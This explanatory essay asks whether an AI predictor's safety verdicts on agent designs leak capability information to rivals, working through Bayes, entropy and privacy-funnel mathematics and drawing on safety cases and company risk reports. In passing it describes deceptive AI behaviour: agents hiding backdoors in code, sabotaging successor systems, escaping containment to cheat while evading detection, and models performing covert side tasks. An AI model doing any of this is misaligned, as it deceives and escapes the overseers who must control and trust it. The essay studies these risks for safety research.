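# Can an AI Agent Design Be Judged Safe Without Revealing That It Works?

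## What would the predictor be asked, and who could learn from its answer?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. A predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. Some researchers want to build a very capable predictor first and then ask it which agents people could safely build.

Suppose such a predictor exists, and a designer at one company asks it whether a *design* would be safe to build. A design is a description of an agent detailed enough to build from, including its architecture, training method and safeguards. The predictor puts the chance of serious harm at one in ten thousand. That is below the company's limit, so the reported answer, or *verdict*, is "safe". A developer at a second company later hears the verdict. This developer has seen a summary of the design, enough to copy the main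 idea, and thought it was clever but would probably never train properly. Should the verdict change the developer's mind about whether it would train?

A design *works* if, once built, it reaches a stated level of capability, such as running a software project for a month without help. The designer didn't ask about that, but it may be all the second developer cares about. The second developer is a *rival*, meaning anyone who learns of a verdict and could use it to build an agent, with or without the precautions. A rival need not be hostile, or even a competitor. The *leak* is the change that the verdict causes in a reader's belief about whether the design works. It doesn't include anything a rival infers from the fact that a rich company submitted the design at all.

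### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), is a prominent proposal for a predictor of this kind. It has two main parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the evidence. An inference machine takes a question and returns a probability, averaging over the theories instead of relying only on the best one.

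They foresee three uses for the system. It could help human scientists with their research. It could act as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. And it could help people build smarter AI, up to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability), without relying on agents to do the work.

The third proposed use involves verdicts on designs. The system would help human scientists determine whether a superintelligent agent can be designed to be assuredly safe and, if so, how. The alternative is that some fundamental obstacle prevents it, perhaps one that gets worse as computing power grows. Scientists could also ask smaller questions, such as whether the assurances would be hard or only probabilistic, which experiments would distinguish between the competing hypotheses, and whether any research path offers strong assurances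 at every step. It is difficult to see how anyone could work out how to design a safe agent without judging particular designs, so the exchange between the designer and the predictor is a simplified version of one part of this programme.

Bengio and colleagues argue against putting these questions to the capable agents that already exist, because an untrusted agent might fool its users into building something that serves the agent's own goals, for example by proposing code with a back door that reviewers cannot find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio similarly warned that AI may soon write research code too complicated for people to read in full, and that a secretly deceptive system could then sabotage its successors. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment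 to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection. The argument seems right that a predictor with no motive to deceive would be safer to ask than such an agent. It gives less reason to trust the predictor's competence, since the predictor could still be wrong about a design.

One reason the 2025 paper gives for wanting a superintelligent agent is defence against rogue systems. Such a system could emerge if hostile actors turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and treaties can reduce that risk but not remove it. The proposal therefore assumes that rivals exist, some of them hostile. Their existence helps justify asking the predictor for safe designs, but they might also benefit from learning its answer.

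### The 2026 safety argument

In July 2026, LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a formal version of the safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds two requirements that matter for the leak.

The first concerns the training data. Before training, a processing step labels most text as a claim that somebody made, and keeps a separate form for statements of fact. Users then put their questions in the factual form. The aim is for the predictor to estimate what is true, whereas an ordinary language model might imitate what a designer or a reviewer would say. The rival at dinner would find an honest predictor's verdict much harder to discount than a designer's boast.

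The second requirement is that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. The authors call this consequence invariance. It supports their main theorem, which limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with its guardrail in place. The limit is the product of two numbers:

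- the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found among randomly initialised ones that have about the same training error;
- the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

The paper argues that the first number is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgments. In its example, a chatbot can do severe damage only if its guardrail errs at 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000). The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure only gives a sense of scale. The paper argues that the second number is also small, because nothing in training favors the dangerous predictors. The algebra is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on these two numbers. The paper acknowledges that neither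 can be computed directly in practice.

A predictor trained for consequence invariance does not choose answers based on what happens afterward, so it will not distort a verdict to keep information from a rival. Any decision to withhold an answer has to come from the software around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues include a guardrail that, before the system releases an answer, uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of harm compared with staying silent. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system returns no prediction. In principle, the guardrail could count a leak to a reckless rival as one such harm, but a rival who knows the rule can still learn something from the silence.

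The theorem covers only hidden goals inside the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. According to the paper, the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero intends to build such systems itself. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that you can get a policy for acting by asking the predictor how likely each of many actions is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. Others could leave out the safety goal. Someone with unrestricted access to the predictor could therefore ask it directly which designs work, without needing a leak. The leak matters for people who hear the predictor's answers but can't ask it questions.

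Nearly everyone may have to learn the predictor's verdicts second-hand. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic about a public version in which people could ask only factual questions, could not ask about the behaviour of agents, and would get no answer that a second copy of the system judged likely to cause significant harm. The ban on questions about agents seems to cover "Would this agent hurt anyone?" If it does, only a small group of approved people would get verdicts on designs directly, and everyone else would learn them from a press release, a regulator's decision, a product launch or an employee who talked.

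The full system does not exist yet, and LawZero plans to start with a guardrail and build up from there. Its descriptions of the third use have become more general. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, lists AI safety among several fields in which the system should speed up research. On its research page, LawZero describes advancing the understanding of AI's risks and how to avoid them. These descriptions leave room for verdicts on designs but don't commit anyone to issuing them.

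### Measuring the leak

We can measure how much a verdict reveals using three ideas from probability theory, all of which we can explain with two coins.

A drawer holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone takes one at random, tosses it and reports heads. How likely is it that this is the two-headed coin? Bayes' rule gives the answer. For any hypothesis A and evidence B,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B),

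where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The two-headed coin had a probability of 1/2 before the toss and always lands heads, which gives 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 on top. Heads was going to come up with probability 3/4 overall: 1/2 by way of the two-headed coin and 1/4 by way of the fair one. Dividing 1/2 by 3/4 gives 2/3. The report has moved the belief from 1/2 to 2/3.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a question with possible answers of probability p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

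H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. An even chance between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. Before the toss, the question of which coin it is carries 1 bit. After heads, with the odds at two to one, 0.918 bits remain. After tails nothing remains, because only the fair coin can land tails.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy. Heads comes up three times in four, so the uncertainty left after a toss is on average 3/4 × 0.918 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.689 bits. The toss therefore carries 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits about which coin it was.

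The same numbers apply to designs. The two-headed coin stands for a design that doesn't work, which always gets the verdict "safe" because it builds nothing powerful enough to hurt anyone. The fair coin stands for a design that works, supposing that half of those are safe. A reader who starts at even odds and hears "safe" should now give the design a one-in-three chance of working, so in this setup the developer at dinner should think it *less* likely to work than before. Hearing "unsafe" would show that the design works, since only a working design can get that verdict. The leak is 0.311 bits.

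That figure is an average over two unequal verdicts, since "safe" barely changes the reader's belief while "unsafe" settles whether the design works. The leak also depends on what the reader already believed, so it can only be stated for a reader with particular prior beliefs. Someone who was already 90% sure that the design works starts with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and for that person the verdict leaks about 0.09 bits on average. Hearing "safe" leaves this reader less certain than before, at 82%. A single answer can add uncertainty in this way, although on average an answer never does.

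The number of bits a verdict leaks also doesn't measure how valuable the leak is to a rival. Whether a design works is a yes-or-no question, so no verdict can leak more than 1 bit about it, but that bit might save a rival anywhere from no time to years of work on the wrong approach.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to choose informative experiments by estimating how much information each would yield about the competing theories. Such a system could in principle also estimate how much one of its own verdicts would reveal to a reader, if it were told what the reader already believes.

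### Three ways a safety answer can carry capability information

The coin example shows one of them. If "safe" means that building the design would cause no harm, a design that doesn't work counts as safe, so the verdict depends by definition on whether the design works. One could instead ask whether the design would cause harm if it worked, but the proposed guardrail may reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable.

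A negative answer can also narrow a rival's search. Suppose exactly one of eight candidate designs works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The rival faces 3 bits of uncertainty. If the predictor reports that four of the designs are harmless because they never learn to plan, and the rival's goal requires planning, only four designs and 2 bits of uncertainty remain, even though nobody has told the rival which one works. An "unsafe" verdict can also narrow the search for someone who doesn't care about precautions, because it may identify the one design powerful enough to be worth stealing.

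Lastly, the answer can leak capability through the evidence behind it. Suppose the question leaves capability out, but the signs that make the predictor confident about safety are also signs of a capable system, such as following complicated instructions reliably in unfamiliar situations. Suppose also that 80% of the designs that work would get "safe", against 40% of those that don't. A reader who gave the design even odds of working would raise that to two in three on hearing "safe", and the leak is about 0.12 bits. In the coin example, the same answer lowered that reader's estimate. A rival who doesn't know how the question was framed and what the answer rests on can't tell which way to update.

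The predictor may also release the evidence behind its verdict. In the 2026 design, the system can explain its number by returning the intermediate statements that led to it. In the 2025 proposal, a person can ask for a detailed justification of each step. Whether a design works is still at most 1 bit of information, but how it works can take thousands of bits to describe, and no similar limit applies to how much of that an explanation might reveal. Reviewers have good reason to want the explanation, because without it they must take the verdict on trust, but it is also the part a rival would most like to read.

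## Does "safe" depend on whether the design works?

A design can work and then do harm, or it can fail and do harm anyway. The chance of harm is therefore the sum of two products:

P(harm) = P(works) × P(harm if it works) + P(fails) × P(harm if it fails).

Suppose that failure is harmless, so the second product is zero. Two different designs can then have the same one-in-ten-thousand figure that came from the first company's predictor. One works half the time, and does serious harm in 1 out of 5,000 cases when it works. The other works 1 time in 5,000, and does serious harm in half of those cases. Both figures are below the company's limit, so both designs count as "safe". But the first is a promising design with a small risk, while the second is almost certainly useless and would be dangerous if it worked.

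The designer asked, "Would building this cause harm?" An answer to that question is an *unconditional verdict*. Under such a verdict, a design that doesn't work counts as harmless unless the failure itself does damage.

The formula holds whatever the numbers are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a similar one in its August 2026 risk report to split the risk from misaligned behaviour into the chance that such behaviour occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called this an accounting identity, which is fine if you can measure the pieces. The same complaint applies here, because even if a good predictor could estimate every piece, someone who hears only an unconditional verdict learns whether the total was small and has to guess why.

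### What a rival should conclude

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 designs that look alike to the second developer, 200 work, and half of those are safe. Of the 800 that don't work, 95% are safe. The other 5% never reach the stated level of capability but still do serious damage, for example by wiping a hospital's records. In this example, the predictor judges every design correctly.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
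|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Fails | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Before any verdict, the developer gives the design a 20% chance of working. If the verdict is "unsafe", the design is one of the 140 in the middle column, 100 of which work, so the chance rises to 71%. If the verdict is "safe", it is one of the other 860, 100 of which work, and the chance falls to 12%. An "unsafe" verdict therefore gives a rival who doesn't care about precautions more reason to pursue the design.

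The verdict leaks only about 0.16 bits on average, because "safe" is far more common than "unsafe" and changes the estimated probability that the design works by eight percentage points, compared with fifty-one for "unsafe".

Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly if we use odds. The odds that the design works start at 1 to 4. To update them, we multiply by the rate at which working designs get the verdict, divided by the rate at which failed designs get it. For "unsafe" that ratio is 0.5/0.05 = 10, which turns 1 to 4 into 10 to 4. For "safe" it is 0.5/0.95, a little over a half. Whether "safe" raises or lowers the odds therefore depends on whether working designs get that verdict more often than failed ones. If the two rates were equal, the verdict would reveal nothing about whether the design works.

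Now suppose that making a design safe takes competence, so 90% of the 200 working designs are safe but only 50% of the 800 failed ones are. The safe designs then include 180 that work and 400 that don't. Learning that a design is safe raises the chance that it works from 20% to 31%, and learning that it is unsafe lowers that chance to 5%.

### Which real designs are like this?

Self-driving cars fit the second set of numbers. Their makers want them to drive well, and a car that can't recognise a cyclist is unsafe because it doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues mention self-driving and medical diagnosis as narrow tasks whose systems a guardrail could check. For either kind of system, a verdict of "safe" comes close to revealing that the design works. This assumes that someone puts the car on the road. A car that won't start is safe but useless, so the predictor needs information about what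 people will do with the design after they build it.

General agents mostly fit the first set of numbers, at least for the harms that worry their developers most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes catastrophic sabotage as very unlikely if AI models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work, but highly plausible if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Sabotaging a company's research unnoticed is difficult, so a system that can't finish ordinary research tasks probably can't do it.

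In April 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly the one that behaved most as intended. But the company thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) recounts the company's comparison of the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. In the formula, better behaviour can lower the chance of harm from each task while greater capability raises the stakes and the number of tasks. This is one company's judgement about its own models, and it doesn't quantify either effect.

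Which set of numbers applies can also depend on how harm is defined. In its February report, Anthropic counted "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe. According to the blogger thezvi, the August edition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code from the threat it assesses. The blogger objects that most of the damage in OpenAI's recent failures, which led up to a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

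This choice affects the leak as well as safety. In the earlier example, "safe" raised the chance of working to 31%. Suppose that all 400 unsafe failures were honest mistakes and that the 20 unsafe working designs did their damage on purpose. If the predictor's instructions don't count honest mistakes as unsafe, all 800 failures count as safe. "Safe" then covers 980 designs, of which 180 work, so a rival who hears it should lower its estimate of the chance that the design works from 20% to 18%, instead of raising it.

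### Safety cases that rest on weakness

Developers already argue that a system is safe because it is too weak to do harm. Such arguments usually appear in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). It may also be safe because the head of the security firm says so (deference).

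In outline, an *inability argument* starts with a red team, which thinks like an attacker and lists ways a model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them. The team then designs harmless proxy tasks that the model would need to be able to do to carry out any of those plans. If the plan is for the model to survive and copy itself around the internet while earning money, one proxy is setting up an account on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Developers train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting didn't bring out. If it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't carry out the real plans.

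The conclusion also requires that the extra training be good at bringing out hidden abilities, that the model not acquire new ones while in use, and that the red team be about as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues expected the last of these to be hard to show. They recommended a margin of safety, which developers can establish by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

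All of this evidence is about capability. If "works" means reaching a dangerous level of capability, an inability argument shows that the design is very unlikely to work, but it includes no estimate of how likely harm would be if the design did work. A developer therefore has no separate safety information to publish while withholding the information about capability.

A predictor's verdict on a design would be a case of deference, and it could rest on any of the other three kinds of argument. Someone who hears only that the diamond is safe can't tell whether the robber is an infant or a prisoner. That difference matters to a person looking to hire a thief, who has no use for an infant but might think a prisoner worth breaking out.

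Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but they didn't expect them to last, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They predicted that developers would rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference to AI advisers. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case for the systems of the time that still relied on inability. Its main claim was that the system was not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried, and the supporting evidence was that the system stayed below a list of capability limits.

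Anthropic (2025) focused its pilot report on sabotage risk on one model, Claude Opus 4, but set out the analysis so that it could also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. A much more capable model would presumably need a new argument. By February 2026, the inability argument had become harder to make for automated research. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, "due to the capability limitations". But the model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, and Anthropic had decided that it could rule out a match for an entry-level researcher only below 0.6. It therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. According to Anthropic's summary, none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level colleague within three months. The gaps they named included week-long tasks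 with unclear goals.

METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains.

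A rival who wanted a fully automated AI researcher learned from the rating that Opus 4.6 wasn't one, but a rival who wanted a coding agent learned almost nothing from it, because Anthropic said in the same report that the model performed long software tasks to a high standard. An inability argument sets an upper limit on capability, and a rival learns something from that limit only if it is near the level the rival needs.

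Over the summer of 2026, the argument held for some risks and weakened for others. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic still said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its own researchers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company was less confident in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

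Other parts of the safety case also rely on the models being unable to do something. Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment relies on the claim that its models are bad at acting covertly, and thezvi notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling the contents of its extended thinking.

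A verdict that a design is safe because it is too weak probably reveals more the closer the design is to being dangerous. Nobody would learn anything from hearing that GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because everyone already believes it. If informed people are evenly split on whether a new model can automate research, a reliable statement that it is too weak to do so carries one bit of information.

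### Asking what would happen if it worked

One remedy is to give a *conditional verdict*, which is an answer to "if this worked, would it cause harm?" It depends only on P(harm if it works). The two designs that shared the one-in-ten-thousand figure now have different figures, 1 in 5,000 for the first and 1 in 2 for the second. A design can no longer pass just because it is useless, and a developer can't respond with an inability argument, because the ability is already assumed.

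Some of the leak remains, because designs that would be dangerous if they worked may also be more likely to work. Suppose, using invented percentages, that designs come in two equally common families. Ambitious designs work 40% of the time, and 20% of them are safe if they work. Restricted designs work 5% of the time, and 90% of them are safe if they work. Bengio and colleagues list restrictions that could put a design in the second family, such as narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and short-term plans. These restrictions seem likely to reduce capability.

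Someone who doesn't know the family starts with a 22.5% chance that the design works. "Unsafe if it worked" fits 80% of ambitious designs and 10% of restricted ones, so the design is now ambitious with probability 8/9. The chance that it works becomes

8/9 × 40% + 1/9 × 5% = 36%.

If the predictor answers "safe if it worked", the probability that the design is ambitious is only 2/11, and the chance that it works falls to 11%. The question assumes that the design works, but the answer still changes the reader's belief about whether it does, because it gives some evidence about what kind of design it is.

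Changing the question is still worthwhile. In this example, the conditional verdict leaks about 0.06 bits. If failure is harmless, an unconditional verdict on the same designs would leak about 0.45 bits, roughly seven times as much, because "unsafe" would prove that the design works and "safe" would lower the chance that it works to 7%.

The conditional verdict reveals even less to a reader who already knows the design's family. The second developer has seen a summary of the design and may recognise it as ambitious. The calculation assumes that, within a family, whether a design works is unrelated to whether it would be safe if it did. If so, the developer's estimate that the design works stays at 40% after the conditional verdict, whereas an unconditional "safe" would have cut it to 12%. Real designs won't divide into families this neatly, and a predictor may notice details that even an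 expert reader has missed, so the conditional verdict would probably still reveal something about whether a design works, even within a family.

The direction of the remaining leak isn't fixed either. Suppose the families differ in how well their designers understand them. Among well-understood designs, 40% might work and 90% might be safe if they worked, compared with 5% and 20% for the rest. A verdict of "safe if it worked" would then raise a design's chance of working from 22.5% to 34%, and "unsafe if it worked" would lower it to 9%. I don't know how to settle which pattern holds without looking at actual designs.

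### Premises that are too improbable

Conditional questions have a further problem when the design is very unlikely to work. The probability of harm given that the design works is a ratio:

P(harm if it works) = P(works and causes harm) / P(works).

If the design cannot work at all, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined. Bengio and colleagues point out that any answer would then satisfy the predictor's training objective, which they compare to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They consider this a safety problem because a hidden agent inside the system could choose among equally good answers to influence the world. They therefore want each question to have exactly one correct answer.

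A premise that is merely improbable causes a milder form of the same problem. For both designs, the predictor estimates P(works and causes harm) at 1 in 10,000. If that estimate could be off by half in either direction, the conditional risk is between 1 and 3 in 10,000 for the design that works half the time, but between 25% and 75% for the design that works 1 time in 5,000. A predictor could avoid the division by learning conditional probabilities directly, but it would still have very little evidence about what happens in such unlikely cases.

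The verdict on a design, given that it works, also depends on how an unlikely design would come to work. The predictor averages over theories. Suppose it gives 99% probability to a theory on which training produces only simple habits and the design works 1% of the time, and 1% to a theory on which training produces a skilled long-range planner and the design works 90% of the time. Given that the design works, the planner theory has a probability of 48%. If the predictor had started that theory at 0.5%, the figure would be 31%. A tiny change in a belief that hardly matters for ordinary questions can therefore change the conditional verdict substantially.

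Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises, and also those with premises below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. It could instead pass difficult cases to a human. The 2025 proposal allows hypothetical questions about worlds that differ from ours, such as one in which nobody reads the predictor's answer, but the probability is still undefined if the scenario flatly contradicts the training data.

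The rule seems sensible for getting reliable answers, but it also appears to create a new leak. If the system rejects the question "if this design works, would it cause harm?" because the premise is too improbable, the asker learns that the design probably fails. Bengio and colleagues do not state this; it is an inference from their proposal.

That leak could be larger than the one the conditional question was meant to remove. Suppose that 60% of the designs submitted have almost no chance of working, and the other 40% work half the time. A reader who can't tell them apart would give each design about a 20% chance of working. If the predictor recognises the hopeless designs and the guardrail rejects questions about them, a rejection lowers the reader's estimate to nearly zero. Getting an answer, whether "safe if it worked" or "unsafe if it worked", raises the estimate to 50% before the reader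 considers what the answer says. Seeing whether the question was answered therefore leaks about 0.32 bits, twice what the unconditional verdict leaked in the table of 1,000 designs.

A rejection would be weaker evidence if the system also refused to give answers that would be harmful to release, and used the same wording for both. If it refused half of the questions about the workable designs for that reason, a refusal would lower the reader's estimate only to 12.5%. But the designer would lose half of the useful verdicts, and an answer would still raise the estimate to 50%.

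The designer could try to avoid rejection by assuming less capability, asking what would happen if the agent could run a software project for a day instead of a month. That premise is more probable, so the guardrail may accept it. But if the designer asks about an hour, a day, a week and a month, and the rejections begin at a week, anyone who sees the exchange can make a fair estimate of how capable the predictor expects the design to be.

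## Can a verdict inform about safety and say nothing about capability?

Conditional questions make the leak smaller, but about 0.06 bits remained in the example with ambitious and restricted designs. A cleverer form of answer might remove the rest, or it might be impossible to reveal anything about safety without also revealing something about capability. Information theorists have studied nearly the same problem to protect privacy, and the answer depends on what whoever writes the message knows.

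Let S be the design's safety in the unconditional sense, either "safe" or "unsafe", and let C be its capability, either "works" or "fails". Y is the message that readers get, and the *sender* is whoever composes it, probably the software around the predictor. A reader learns I(S;Y) bits about safety from the message, and the leak is the I(C;Y) bits they learn about capability.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, gave this trade-off its name, the *privacy funnel*. In their setting, a person wants to share some data with a company but keep a related fact private. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, give the example of someone who hands over film ratings to get recommendations and would rather not reveal their politics. The person sets a minimum R for the useful information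 and looks for the message that leaks least:

minimise I(C;Y), subject to I(S;Y) ≥ R.

*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) reverses the problem by fixing the largest acceptable leak and maximising the useful information.

A rival presumably cares about money more than bits, but there is a link between the two. Suppose a rival has to bet on whether the design works, and no outcome gains or loses more than L. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that hearing the message improves the rival's average result by at most

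2√2 × L × √I(C;Y),

with the leak in natural units (1 bit is 0.693 of them). If L is $100 million, a leak of 0.001 bits is worth at most about $7.4 million. For a leak of 0.155 bits the ceiling is $93 million, which is hardly a ceiling at all. The square root is to blame, since cutting the leak a hundredfold lowers the ceiling only tenfold. If the leak is exactly zero, though, the rival gains nothing, whatever the bet.

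A message with zero leak has *perfect privacy*. A reader who gave the design a 20% chance of working before the message still gives it 20% afterwards, whichever message arrives. Silence also achieves this, so the question is whether a message can have perfect privacy and still inform anyone about safety.

### When the sender knows only whether the design is safe

If the sender works from the safety verdict alone, the answer is no, unless safety has nothing to do with capability. The proof is short. Pick any message y. The sender uses it with probability a for safe designs and probability b for unsafe ones. The sender may toss coins but doesn't look at C. Write w for the share of working designs that are safe, and f for the share of failing designs that are safe. Then

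P(y | works) = a·w + b·(1 − w)

P(y | fails) = a·f + b·(1 − f)

and the difference between them is

(a − b)(w − f).

For zero leak, this difference must be zero for every message. If a = b for every message, safe and unsafe designs get each message equally often, so nobody learns anything about safety. Otherwise w = f, which means that safety and capability are unrelated. Asoodeh and Calmon likewise conclude that perfect privacy is impossible when the variable behind the message has only two values.

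In the earlier table of 1,000 designs, of which 20% work, w is 50% and f is 95%. The plain verdict gives 0.584 bits of information about safety, the maximum possible here, and also reveals 0.155 bits about whether a design works.

Adding noise doesn't get around the proof, and it reduces the safety information in proportion to the leak. If the sender reverses one verdict in four at random, readers get 0.093 bits about safety and the leak falls to 0.026 bits. Both shrink by a factor of about six, so the leak per bit of safety information stays at 0.27. Publishing only a random half of the verdicts doesn't change that ratio either.

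The sender can do somewhat better by confirming a random half of the safe designs and staying silent about everything else. Readers then learn 0.126 bits about safety and 0.025 bits about capability, a leak of 0.20 bits per bit about safety. This works because "safe" changes a reader's estimate of capability much less than "unsafe" does, and the sender never says "unsafe". But half the safe designs go unconfirmed, and some information about capability still leaks.

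### More than two grades of safety

Perfect privacy is possible in theory if a predictor grades safety more finely than "safe" or "unsafe". *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives the condition. Each safety grade has a column of two numbers, the chance that a design of that grade works and the chance that it fails. A message can be informative about safety and leak nothing about capability exactly when these columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some sum of them with positive and negative weights is zero. Three columns of two numbers are always linearly dependent, so three grades are enough when C has only two values. Two columns would have to be identical, which is again the case where safety and capability are unrelated.

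Calmon and colleagues reach an equivalent condition that also shows how to build the message. The sender needs to give each grade a score, not all zero, so that the scores average zero among the designs that work and also among those that fail. The sender then tosses a coin for each design, biased slightly by its grade's score, and publishes the result. The coin comes up heads equally often for working and failing designs, but more often for some grades than others.

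For example, suppose 40% of designs are "safe", 20% are "doubtful" and 40% are "unsafe", and that 10%, 20% and 30% of them work, respectively. The scores 1, −4 and 1 meet the condition. The sender doesn't need a coin here and can simply announce whether a design is "doubtful" or "clear-cut". Of the doubtful designs, 20% work. The clear-cut designs are half safe and half unsafe, so 20% of them work too. The leak is therefore zero, and readers learn 0.72 bits about the safety grade.

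Unfortunately, they have learned that the design is either very safe or very unsafe. Nobody could decide whether to build it on that basis.

The same problem can arise with other numbers. For the leak to be zero, the designs behind each message must work 20% of the time on average. If the safest designs work less often than that, any message about them must also cover some less safe designs to raise the average, so the sender can never single out the safest grade, which is what a designer most wants to hear about. Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the most informative leak-free message with standard optimisation software. In one of their examples, it carries 0.91 of a possible 1.75 bits, which is a lot of information, but the optimisation ignores whether anyone could use it.

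Judging many designs in one batch has the same problem. Calmon and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable leak per bit of useful information falls at least exponentially with the number of independent cases. For designs like those in the table of 1,000, a batch of eleven is enough to bring this ratio below one in a million. But the scores that achieve this multiply together one number for each design, positive if the design is safe and negative if it isn't. They give readers only a faint hint about whether the number of unsafe designs in the batch is odd or even.

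### When the sender also knows whether the design works

The sender can protect the secret, C, much better if it can look at C while composing the message, because it can then cancel out C's influence.

The *functional representation lemma* guarantees a message that is independent of C and that, together with C, determines S. If S and C have two values each, three different messages are enough. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) uses the lemma to compare senders who can see the private variable (here, C) with senders who can't.

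The lemma doesn't guarantee that the message is informative about S to someone who doesn't know C. Rassouli and Gündüz show that a sender who sees both variables can always find an informative message that reveals nothing about C, unless C already determines S. For example, if every working design were unsafe and every failing one safe, any information about a design's safety would also be information about whether it works.

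For the table of 1,000 designs, the three messages are "safe either way", "safe only if it fails" and "unsafe either way". The sender assigns them as follows:

- The 100 designs that work and are safe all get "safe either way".
- Of the 100 that work and are unsafe, 90 get "safe only if it fails" and 10 get "unsafe either way", by lot.
- Of the 760 that fail and are safe, 400 get "safe either way" and 360 get "safe only if it fails", also by lot.
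- The 40 that fail and are unsafe all get "unsafe either way".

Counting them up gives this table:

| Message | Works | Fails | Total | Of these, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe either way | 100 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Safe only if it fails | 90 | 360 | 450 | 360 |
| Unsafe either way | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 860 |

In every row, one design in five works. Working and failing designs both get the three messages 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. A rival who hears any of the messages still gives the design a 20% chance of working, so the leak is zero.

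Readers do learn about safety. After "safe either way" they can be certain that the design is safe, and after "unsafe either way" that it isn't. Only "safe only if it fails" leaves them in doubt, with an 80% chance that the design is safe and 0.722 bits of uncertainty. It goes to 45% of designs, so the messages deliver

0.584 − 0.45 × 0.722 = 0.259 bits,

or 44% of what the plain verdict delivers.

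The sender can't improve on this. Zamani and colleagues derive an exact formula for the maximum when the useful variable has two values, and for these numbers it gives 0.259 bits. If the sender combined the same shares differently, so that some designs were classed as "safe only if it works", the message would still satisfy the lemma but would deliver only 0.19 bits.

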